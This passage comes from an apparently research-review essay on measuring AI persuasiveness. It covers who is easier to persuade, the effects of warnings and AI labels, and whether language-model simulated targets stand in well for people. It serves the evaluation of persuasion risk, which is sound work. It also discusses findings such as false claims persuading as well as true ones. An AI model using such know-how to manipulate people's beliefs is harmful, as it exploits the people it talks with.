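Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the targets in the policy chats changed AI's lead. Even if none of them mattered, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one looked significant, assuming the tests were independent. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, only two characteristics remained significant.

AI's lead varied with two characteristics of the target. It was larger among people who agreed less with the stance beforehand (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 at the 75th) and among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th).

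Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the result for prior agreement may partly reflect that people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale. This could explain nearly all of the difference. Suppose the two percentiles were at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, leaving 70 and 30 points of room. If AI's lead were always 12.4% of the available room, it would be 8.7 points for people who started lower and 3.7 for those who started higher, which matches the published figures. The real percentiles may have been elsewhere, but evaluators shouldn't treat the difference as evidence that AI is especially good at persuading opponents.

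However, AI has a large lead among opponents. Of the targets who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Differences in how much room targets had to move can't explain this gap, because the AI and the humans both talked to people who started out opposed. But the gap doesn't show whether AI's lead is smaller among supporters, who can't switch to a stance they already hold.

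Well-informed people were persuaded only 1.6 points less than others. This difference is harder to explain by how much room people had to increase their agreement, unless well-informed people also agreed more at the start. A plausible explanation is that the AI persuades by supplying many facts, and well-informed people have already heard more of them.

The researchers also looked at AI's lead separately within 49 subgroups. In 45 of them, the lead was significant and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. This is good evidence that the overall result doesn't depend on one kind of person. But detecting a difference between subgroups takes far more people than detecting a lead within each one, so the study could have missed small differences by the other 12 characteristics.

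### People committed to a conspiracy theory

An average effect can also hide people who refuse to change their minds at all. Wardle, Brown and Scales analyzed the transcripts that Costello and colleagues published from their study of conspiracy beliefs, and found that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a theory (*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, 2026).

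Some of these participants dismissed the AI as naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, meaning that people attribute a human failing to the AI and use it as a reason to reject what it says. Others said that liberals program all chatbots, or that there was no point in arguing with a computer.

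A lack of room on the rating scale can't explain why the most committed believers resist persuasion. Someone who rates their belief at 100 can drop further than someone at 60, so the scale alone would make the most committed believers look easier to persuade.

It is less clear whether participants' view of the AI caused their resistance. A participant who calls the AI gullible may be giving their real reason for resisting, or may have decided to resist and then looked for a reason. Wardle and colleagues recommend asking people what they think of the AI before the conversation, which would help distinguish these cases.

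The AI's instructions included each participant's belief rating, so it may have argued differently with committed believers. If so, some of the difference in results between targets comes from what the AI wrote. Comparing its messages to people with strong and weak beliefs would help check this.

Wardle and colleagues also suggest that a frustrating conversation might strengthen a belief, although the evidence for such backfire effects is contested. An evaluator should report how many targets moved away from the persuader's position and compare that with the control group, where some people will move away from it anyway.

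### Finding out that the AI was wrong

Most persuasion experiments pair the target with an AI they have never used. Outside the laboratory, many people have used the same chatbot for months and have some idea of how often it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether such a track record matters.

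Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer in that final conversation.

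| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation? | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had been right half the time | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI, 140 Prolific workers | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
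| 4: Human advisor, 123 Prolific workers | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants relied much less on an AI that had misled them if they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not significantly change how much they relied on it. The third experiment assigned feedback at random, so differences between the students recruited can't explain the contrast. This experiment was also a harder test for the AI, which had to argue for a wrong answer to the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

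Students noticed some of the falsehoods even without feedback. When the AI argued for the right answer in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it, compared with 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet students who had heard only wrong answers were no warier of the AI by the fifth conversation, which suggests they could doubt a particular claim without concluding that the AI was unreliable.

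Another 217 students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint saying which answer was supposedly correct. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from an AI that had always been right and 6% followed one from an AI that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The AI's track record therefore mattered even without conversation, so people may simply be learning how reliable a source is, as they would with a weather forecast.

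The fourth experiment shows that an advisor's track record can also change AI's lead over humans. Across all five conversations, including those in which the advisor and participant agreed from the start, participants ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human. In the final conversations, where the advisor and participant always disagreed, AI's lead was 10 percentage points if the advisor had been right half the time and 39 points if the advisor had always been right.

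The researchers assigned the track records at random, so this is much better evidence about causes than a comparison of age groups. Human advisors gained almost nothing from a perfect record, possibly because they often couldn't explain the right answer. When they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

These percentages may not apply elsewhere. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they had little reason to resist persuasion, and all five conversations took place in one session. Feedback is also rarely so quick or clear outside the study. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's career advice may never find out whether it was good.

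### When the AI's influence fades over a session

Liu and colleagues found that people can become harder for an AI to persuade within a single quiz. They paid participants for correct answers to ten questions and paid human persuaders for persuading them to choose an assigned answer, right or wrong. On the first question, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. This lead shrank by about one point per question, while human persuaders stayed equally persuasive. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 showed a similar decline.

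Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, while its success at arguing for right answers didn't fall significantly. Among participants who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer after Claude had argued for the wrong one, agreement with Claude fell from 73% before this happened to 61% afterwards. The same experience with human persuaders made no significant difference.

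The experiments without feedback by Jones and colleagues didn't find that wrong answers reduced the AI's influence, but they may have missed the effect. A decline of 1.6 points per question adds up to only about 6 points over four questions, and groups of around 50 people are too small to detect that reliably. Liu and colleagues' participants also had money at stake, which may have made them more alert to mistakes.

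### Confidence and thinking style

In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were more confident in their answer were less likely to switch. That sounds like resistance to persuasion, but unsure people also change their answers more when nobody persuades them. The researchers allow for this with a baseline. If *c* is a person's confidence as a share between 0 and 1, they assume that the chance of switching without persuasion is

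(1 − *c*) / 2

Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who is certain would never switch. In the first experiment, the final question was one each student felt unsure about, and the baseline averaged 40%. In the third, the final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the baseline was about 3%.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. For example, among students who received feedback from an AI that had always been right, 95% switched in the first experiment and 67% in the third.

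| Measure | Unsure students (Experiment 1) | Confident students (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who switched | 95% | 67% |
| Share who switched, minus the baseline | 55 points | 64 points |
| Share of the possible increase above the baseline | 92% | 66% |

Whether unsure or confident students seem easier to persuade depends on the measure. Unsure students have higher raw figures, but confident students show a larger increase over the baseline. Only 60% of unsure students were left to persuade above the baseline, compared with 97% of confident students, and a larger share of those unsure students were persuaded. An evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results and report the others too.

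More confident people were less likely to switch answers, but mainly when they had started with the right one. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the AI's track record was unrelated to whether it was now arguing for the right answer. Among people who started with the right answer, the estimated chance of switching fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. This difference is harder to attribute to the measure, because the baseline is the same for both groups and so can't explain it. Perhaps people who were right got some of their confidence from real knowledge, which helped them spot a bad argument.

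Confidence is still a poor defence in practice, because participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

The researchers also looked at need for cognition, a person's inclination to think hard about things. In the first three experiments combined, the AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation higher a person scored on this trait. After correction for testing all ten traits on the questionnaire, the link was significant for changes in confidence but narrowly missed significance for switching answers (p = 0.054). The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating before an evaluator relies on it.

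Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the start, but they were not detectably less likely to be persuaded by the AI. In the policy chats, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among well-informed people. These findings don't conflict, because the students were tested only with an AI.

### Believing that the partner is an AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of believing that a partner is an AI by having a language model write every message and telling only some participants that they are talking to an AI. Three recent studies did this, and each reached a different conclusion.

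*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued against their position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in arguing with an AI, so they defended their own views less.

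Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no significant difference in belief change between people told they would talk to an AI and people told they would talk to an "expert". All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs.

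Not everyone who was told they were talking to an "expert" believed it was a person. In comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result, but a label that many people doubt or overlook is a weak test of the effect of believing that the partner is human.

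*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI label made the conversation less persuasive. The study used the same procedure for conspiracy theories about COVID-19, and told some people that their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 points with a human one. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral. How much they argued back didn't differ significantly between the labels, which counts against Tomaino's explanation, at least for this topic.

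Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human, leaving about 182 in the human-label group, but excluded no one from the AI-label group for a similar reason. This may inflate the human label's advantage. The 87 resembled the others in age, education and prior belief, but people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If none of the 87 changed their belief, including them would reduce the advantage from about 6 points to under 2. If their beliefs changed as much as those of the AI-label group, the advantage would be about 4 points.

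The topics may explain part of the disagreement. People may readily defer to an AI about exercise times but be more suspicious of one that contradicts them about their health. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people have become warier of AI since the earlier study. Researchers could test the first explanation by randomly assigning both the topic and the label within one experiment. For now, an evaluator can't predict whether hiding the AI's identity will raise or lower its score.

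### Distrust and warnings

Findings on trust in AI are more consistent than findings on the label. *Just the Facts* found that trust somewhat moderated the effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) cite two other studies in which people who distrusted AI changed their minds less. But people who trust AI differ from others in many ways, so these comparisons can't show that trust itself causes the difference.

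Orchinik and Rand came closer to testing the cause by making people more suspicious. In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, they showed randomly chosen participants a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. An AI then tried to change the participants' views on housing policy in one experiment and on one of 15 political questions in the other.

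The warning reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this added no detectable protection. Overall trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made people more careful in that conversation without putting them off AI altogether.

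The researchers got the 48% figure by calculating the percentage reduction for each topic and averaging those percentages. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning removed 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. Neither experiment had a control conversation, so the 8.4 points also include some drift unrelated to the AI. The warning clearly helped, but it is safer to say that it reduced the change by between a quarter and a half than to say it reduced it by half.

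An earlier result from *Just the Facts* is compatible with this. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, but the range of uncertainty included a reduction of half.

Suspicion of a particular bias seems to have a similar effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an AI persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. The stronger of the study's two treatments also slightly reduced people's general trust in chatbots, by 0.10 standard deviations, while the general warning did not detectably reduce it.

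Consent forms can also act as warnings. A form that explains in detail how an AI might manipulate people could reduce the effect the study is meant to measure. Every group in a study should therefore read the same form, and the published report should quote its wording. If two models are tested under different forms, a difference in their results may be due to the forms.

### Telling the AI about its target

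If people respond to different arguments, an AI that knows something about its target should be more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where 900 people had short, structured debates with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human who lacked them. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

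In the much larger *Levers* experiments, personal information added only 0.43 points to the AI's effect on average. This conflicts less with Salvi and colleagues' result than it seems to, because their headline figure is AI's lead over humans, which includes everything else that GPT-4 did better. The 0.43 points come from comparing AI with and without personal information, the comparison an evaluator needs to learn what the information contributes.

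To show that personal details helped, the evaluator has to compare the lead with them directly to the lead without them. Finding that only the first is significant isn't enough, because two similar leads can easily fall on either side of the significance threshold. The comparison may also need a large sample. With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 0.43 points with 80% power takes about 34,000 people per group. A study of 900 people could detect only a far larger benefit from personalisation, and might overstate it.

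The format could also matter. In an open conversation, targets explain their views as they go, so an AI can tailor its arguments without being given information about them beforehand. Such information may help more in a short debate, where the AI has fewer chances to learn about the target. Demographic details seem unlikely to be more useful than the opinions and reasons that the AI received in the *Levers* experiments, since a person's stated reasons predict their objections much better than their age does.

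Personalisation probably adds little to political persuasion in an open text chat. An AI with access to years of someone's messages might benefit more from it, but none of the models in the experiments had anything like that.

### Which differences have held up

Five of the differences below appeared in more than one experiment, but for four of them, a single team ran all the experiments.

| Difference | Evidence | Main reason for caution |
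|---|---|---|
| People rely less on an AI after learning that it was wrong | Replicated in three experiments by Jones and colleagues | One team, with instant and reliable feedback |
| Confident people switch answers less often | Replicated in all four of the same experiments | Unsure people also switch more by chance |
| AI's influence fades over a quiz | Found by Liu and colleagues with two models | The decline is slow and mostly involves wrong answers |
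| People who distrust AI change their minds less | Found in several studies | Nobody assigned the distrust at random |
| A warning reduces AI's effect | Replicated in two experiments by Orchinik and Rand | Political topics only, and the size is uncertain |
| AI's lead is larger among people who disagree or know less | One study, by Hackenburg and colleagues | Room on the scale may explain the result for disagreement |
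| AI's lead grows when the advisor has always been right | One experiment by Jones and colleagues | The human advisors often lacked the knowledge to explain right answers |
| People who like to think hard resist more | One pooled analysis by Jones and colleagues | The researchers hadn't planned it |
| Believing that the partner is an AI matters | Three studies with conflicting results | The topics and labels differed |

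Self-rated expertise didn't protect people from being persuaded by the AI, and 12 of the 14 characteristics tested in the policy chats didn't detectably change its lead over human persuaders. Those 12 results give some support for using the average lead, because a very large difference would probably have shown up. They are much weaker evidence about whether the AI's own effect varies, because a characteristic that makes people easier for anyone to persuade would raise the AI's and the humans' effects together and leave the lead unchanged.

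## When a language model stands in for the person

Testing whether an AI persuades some people more than others can take thousands of participants, so evaluators are tempted to have a language model play the target instead. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (2025), for example, both the persuader and the target are language models. This is a fair way to learn how easily language models persuade one another. To support a claim about people, the evaluator also has to show that the simulated target responds to arguments as people do.

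### Building a simulated target

The simplest simulated target is a language model prompted to play the person. Moore and colleagues tested one on PersuasionTrace, their platform for recording people's ratings after every message. They gave the model a proposition and a starting belief, then instructed it to reply as the target and report its current agreement. The model produces the reply and the rating together, and nothing outside the text tracks the target's belief.

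*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated target a persona with personality traits and a speaking style, and hid it from the persuader. For debates, a language model wrote the personas from statistics about real Reddit users, such as the topics they browsed and the kinds of words they used.

Moore and colleagues also built a target that stores its beliefs outside the language model and uses the model only to read and write messages. The beliefs are in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with probabilities, so a change in one belief changes others. For example, the proposition "Social media are making people stupid" becomes more likely if constant scrolling shortens attention spans, and less likely if digital literacy programmes offset the harm.

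A language model proposed four linked beliefs for each of 27 propositions. A second model estimated how likely a random American adult is to hold each combination. The links are therefore language models' guesses about how people think, and nobody has checked most of them against a survey.

### From message to reply

Each Bayesian target starts with a set level of belief and responds to logic, emotion or the speaker's authority. After every message from the persuader, the target goes through three steps.

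In the first step, a language model splits the message into at most five claims and labels each one with the beliefs it concerns, how relevant it is to those beliefs, whether it helps the persuader's case, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.

In the second step, ordinary code updates the beliefs. If a claim supports a belief, the code multiplies the odds of that belief by

1 + *f* × 2(*p* − 0.5)

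where *p* is how strongly the claim supports the persuader's case, from 0 to 1. The force *f* depends on how relevant the claim is and how well its style suits the target.

Suppose a target that responds to logic assigns a 50% probability to the claim that scrolling shortens attention spans. The persuader makes a well-reasoned claim with a force of 0.3 and a support score of 0.9. This raises the odds from 1 to 1.24, and the probability to about 55%. If the target is 66% likely to accept the proposition when it holds this belief and 34% likely when it doesn't, its agreement rises only from 50% to 51.7%.

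In the third step, a language model writes the reply from the updated beliefs, the conversation so far and the list of claims. The model is prompted to acknowledge arguments in the style the target likes and to push back on other styles. As with the rational bot in MindGames, code sets the target's beliefs, but here they can change by degrees and in response to an emotional appeal.

### A persuader with nothing to say

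Moore and colleagues compared six persuaders. Five were language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The sixth was a short program that sent only "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each kind of simulated target.

| Simulated target | Rank of the repeating program, out of six |
|---|---|
| Language model with a starting belief | 2nd |
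| Language model that also sees the linked beliefs | 1st |
| Bayesian target | 6th |

An evaluator using either of the first two targets would have concluded that four or five of the language models were worse at persuasion than a program that repeats itself and gives no reasons. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the simplest target by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, while the repeating program moved it from about 3 to 92.

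The Bayesian target's result follows partly from its design. A bare assertion contains no logic, emotion or appeal to authority, so the update rule gives it very little force. Moore and colleagues also didn't try the repeating program on people. It is very unlikely to persuade them more than GPT-5.4 does, but it might move them a little, and these results can't show whether the Bayesian target moves as much as people would.

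A second test also lacks a human figure to compare with. It compared how far a target moved when the persuader argued for a proposition and when it argued against it. The language model that saw the linked beliefs went from 1% to 93% agreement that felons should regain the right to vote, but stayed at 99% when the persuader argued against it. The average gap between the two directions was 7.7 points for the Bayesian target, 15.4 for the simplest target and 23.6 for the one that saw the linked beliefs. People may also be easier to persuade in one direction, so a smaller gap is not necessarily better.

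### Human-likeness and replay error

Two other tests did use human data. In the first, GPT-5.4 read conversations along with the target's changing ratings and scored how human the target seemed, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian target scored 81.3 and real people scored 80.0. The simplest target scored 64.7, and the one given the linked beliefs scored 64.2.

This is weak evidence because the judge was a language model. When Chen and colleagues had language models judge which Reddit replies had changed someone's mind, the models' judgments matched one another much more closely than they matched those of the people concerned. Models' judgments of what a persuadable person sounds like may likewise match one another better than they match real people. Even a perfect judge of single conversations could miss a problem with the whole group. If every simulated target was persuaded after plausible hesitation,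 each conversation might look human while the average effect was far too large.

The second test, called replay, is better designed. Moore and colleagues used their 84 conversations between people and GPT-5 about social media. People had also rated the linked beliefs before and after these conversations. Moore and colleagues gave simulated targets the same starting beliefs and compared the outcomes with those of people who had started from similar positions. A lower error means a closer match.

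| Prediction comes from | Replay error |
|---|---|
| Bayesian target | 0.1429 |
| Language model that sees the linked beliefs | 0.1450 |
| Language model with a starting belief | 0.1454 |
| Other people | 0.1507 |

The best and worst simulated targets differ by 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues sensibly call this a pilot signal, since they tested only one proposition and one persuader.

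Every simulated target predicted people better than other people did, but a low error doesn't require realistic variety. Suppose people's changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Using one random person to predict another gives an average error of about 23 points, while predicting the average change for everybody gives an average error of about 16. A simulated target with no individuality could therefore do very well on this test.

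The three simulated targets had nearly the same replay error, but the repeating program ranked as either the best persuader or the worst, depending on the target. Evidently, a simulated target can match people's responses to GPT-5 without responding sensibly to other persuaders.

### The same debates with people and their stand-ins

Ψ-Bench reports the most favourable direct comparison between simulated targets and people. Five people wrote profiles of themselves and then debated a language model in 50 conversations. Han and colleagues gave the profiles to simulated targets, which debated the same persuader. A language model scored each conversation's persuasiveness on a nine-point scale. The average score was 4.94 with people and 4.77 with the simulated targets, and the correlation between paired scores was 0.45.

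The averages are encouragingly close. The correlation is moderate, and with 50 conversations its 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.65. The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests because the conversations came from only five people. Some of the correlation may come from the topics. If all the humans and simulated people hold firm on one topic and are flexible on another, their scores will correlate even if the profiles have no effect.

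The study also measured persuasion by the judge's scores instead of asking the five people for their ratings before and after. Because it had only one persuader, it couldn't test whether simulated targets rank persuaders correctly.

Han and colleagues also tested simulated targets on real Reddit debates in which the original poster had marked whether a reply changed their view. When the judge scored the real conversations, a successful one outscored an unsuccessful one 96% of the time. The researchers then replaced the poster's last message with one written by a simulated target. The figure fell to 66.9% with a persona and 60.5% without one, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the information about who had been persuaded was therefore in the real person's reply.

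Simulated targets may also exaggerate the value of personal information. When the ten models tested on Ψ-Bench could read the target's profile, their persuasion scores rose by 18% on average. In the *Levers* experiments with real people, personal information added very little. The measures differ, but there is good reason to expect a larger benefit in simulation, because the model playing the target follows the same profile that the persuader reads. A short description of a real person gives a persuader much less information about how that person will respond.

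### Simulated opinions that move too easily

In larger comparisons, language models matched people less well. *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,080 structured dialogues between language models with different personalities, and the simulated beliefs shifted more than human beliefs do. In a separate comparison of political personas with survey data, the models underestimated how much people within the same group differ.

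Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, ran the same experiment on environmental behaviour with 1,129 real Americans, 1,129 simulated "twins" with the real participants' characteristics, and 1,200 invented personas. Each participant either read a fixed statement or had a standard or personalised chat, and the text used one of four persuasion strategies. Environmental intentions rose by about 0.7 points out of 100 among the real people, 10.7 among the twins and 18.7 among the invented personas.

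The researchers call this the "synthetic persuasion paradox". Real characteristics made the twins more realistic than the invented personas, but the twins still moved about 16 times as far as the people they copied. Their answers about how much single-use plastic they already used even shifted by about 21 points, although a short chat can't change past behaviour. People's answers to the same question hardly changed.

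An evaluator could tolerate exaggerated effects if the strategy that worked best on invented personas also worked best on people. Doudkin and colleagues found some signs that it doesn't. For reported plastic use, the correlation between the changes in people and in personas was −0.97 across four strategies, so strategies that moved one group more tended to move the other less. But all four had effects close to zero on people, so the human ranking was probably mostly noise.

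The way the researchers picked those strategies is a better warning. They first tried seven on 15,000 simulated participants and kept four that did well. Hardly anything then worked on people. They discarded the strategy of presenting scientific information, although giving facts and evidence has been among the most effective strategies in large political experiments. It might have failed here too, but they dropped it after the simulation and didn't test it on people.

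### Errors in direction as well as size

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) show why researchers can't generally correct for simulated people's overreactions by dividing by a fixed factor. They reran 12 published human studies of thinking biases, economic games and social judgement with ten language models. Each model took part under four conditions: with no role, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with demographic details, and with a full life story.

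Where the human study had found an effect, 50% of the simulated results showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Among the results in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Only about a quarter of the simulated results had the right direction and roughly the right size.

People tend to choose a safe option when a problem describes gains and a risky one when it describes losses, but the models often chose the safe option both times. In another study, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves, by 1.71 points. The typical gap in the models' simulated responses was smaller, at 0.63 points.

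More detailed personas didn't reliably help. Adding demographics improved agreement slightly on average. Adding a life story improved some results and worsened others, with no difference on average. Most of these studies don't involve persuasion, and several of the models are small, so the 50% figure may not apply to a simulated target in a debate. But many of the experiments are famous and were very probably described in the models' training data, which should have made their results easier to reproduce than those of a new experiment.

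### What makes a simulated person object

Persuasion also depends on when the target resists. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) studied this in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The main analysis used 1,777 conversations where the AI had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Language models read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real user's message.

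| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

GPT-6 Luna objected just as often when the AI agreed with the user as when it disagreed. It seemed to react mainly to whether the AI was right. When the AI agreed with the user, GPT-6 Luna objected 16% of the time if the AI was right and 58% if it was wrong, and it sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time in the same two cases.

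Other models came closer to people's sensitivity to disagreement, though the two Claude models were tested on only about 200 conversations, and Opus 5.5 still objected far too often. Huang found that showing Luna examples of real replies didn't fix its insensitivity, but telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown helped partly. These comparisons are limited because a language model decided what counted as pushback and whether the AI was correct.

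A simulated target that checks facts could make a persuasion test misleading. In the policy chats, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. If the target catches most false claims, a persuader that invents statistics will score badly in the test but still persuade people. The evaluator would then underestimate the persuasiveness of the model that most needs attention.

### Errors that differ between groups of people

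Customer service provides the clearest evidence that a simulation can match some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks with an AI agent, such as returning an order. They grouped the tasks by difficulty, measured the gap between the agent's success with real and simulated users at each level, and averaged the gaps to get the calibration error.

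| US participants | Agent's success with them | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

Among people over 55, the agent completed 52.1% of tasks for the first group and 33.4% for the second. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the others were Black, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for Indians.

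Part of the error comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. A task counted as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated attempts, and some of those failures would have been bad luck. Real users would then appear to do better than simulated users on these tasks even if both behaved identically. But this affects every group, so it can't easily explain why the error is larger for some groups than others.

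The choice of simulator also affects the results. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 shopping and airline tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to be polite and supply all the details at once. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small trial, a prompt describing how real users behave lowered one model's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

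These numbers don't transfer directly to persuasion. A customer and a service agent want the same thing, so a cooperative simulated customer makes the agent's job easier by giving it information. A persuader wants to change what the target thinks, so a cooperative simulated target may give in. A shop's database also shows whether the agent processed a return, but a change of belief happens in the target, whom the simulation replaces. Errors could therefore be larger in persuasion or affect different groups, such as people who distrust AI, and an evaluator has to measure them again.

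### Checking a simulated target against people

The replay test is a good starting point for a proper check. The main change is to use several persuaders, because a simulated target is most useful for comparing them. The check should include a strong persuader, a weaker one, a program that only repeats the proposition, and a control conversation.

The evaluator randomly assigns people to these conversations and asks for their starting beliefs. The evaluator then matches each person with a simulated counterpart that starts with the same beliefs and talks to the same persuader about the same topic. Without this matching, the simulated targets' beliefs might change more only because they started with more room to move on the scale.

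The evaluator must hold out some of the people, so that nobody uses their answers to write or adjust the simulation. Otherwise the evaluator could keep changing the prompt until the simulation matches everyone's answers, without learning whether it would match a new person's. The evaluator should also hold out some topics and one persuader, because the simulated target will later face new topics and persuaders.

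The evaluator then compares four results. In this invented example, the spread is the standard deviation of individual changes.

| | People | Simulated target A | Simulated target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the strong persuader | 12 points | 12 points | 24 points |
| Effect of the weaker persuader | 8 points | 7 points | 16 points |
| Effect of the repeating program | 1 point | 10 points | 2 points |
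| Spread | 20 points | 6 points | 19 points |

A responds more to empty repetition than to the weaker persuader's arguments, and its reactions vary far less than people's. It would still look perfect if tested only with the strong persuader. B doubles every effect, but it ranks the persuaders correctly and its reactions vary about as much as people's. B is therefore better for choosing between persuaders, but its averages should not be used as predictions.

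Evaluators should decide beforehand how closely simulated results must match human results. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that people and simulated targets agree. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, estimating a persuader's effect on people to within 2 points with 95% confidence takes about 770 people with that persuader and 770 in the control group. Adding simulated conversations can't make up for having too few human participants, because it only makes the estimate of the simulation's behavior more precise.

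When checking whether the simulated target ranks persuaders as people do, the evaluator should count only pairs with a clear difference in the human data. If two persuaders differ by one point, the data may not show which is better, so the simulated target shouldn't be penalized for ranking them in the opposite order. The evaluator should also repeat all four comparisons within groups that matter to the claim, such as older people or those who distrust AI.

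This is a lot of work to avoid testing people, but it is worthwhile when a developer will use the simulated target many times. For a single comparison of two models, it is simpler to test both on people.

### Which uses the agreement would justify

| What matches in held-out people | What the evaluator can use the simulated target for |
|---|---|
| Nothing tested yet | Finding faults in the procedure, and seeing whether a model lies, flatters or refuses to persuade |
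| Ranking of persuaders and response to empty arguments | Choosing which versions to test on people first |
| Average effect as well | Making rough estimates for similar persuaders, topics and people |
| Spread as well, including within groups | Planning sample sizes, and estimating how many people would move a long way |

By this standard, the Bayesian target has passed a useful test of common sense, but nobody has compared its ranking of persuaders with people's. Ψ-Bench has a promising match on average scores, but only for one persuader and with a language model as judge. Either could help a developer decide what to look at first. For service agents, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

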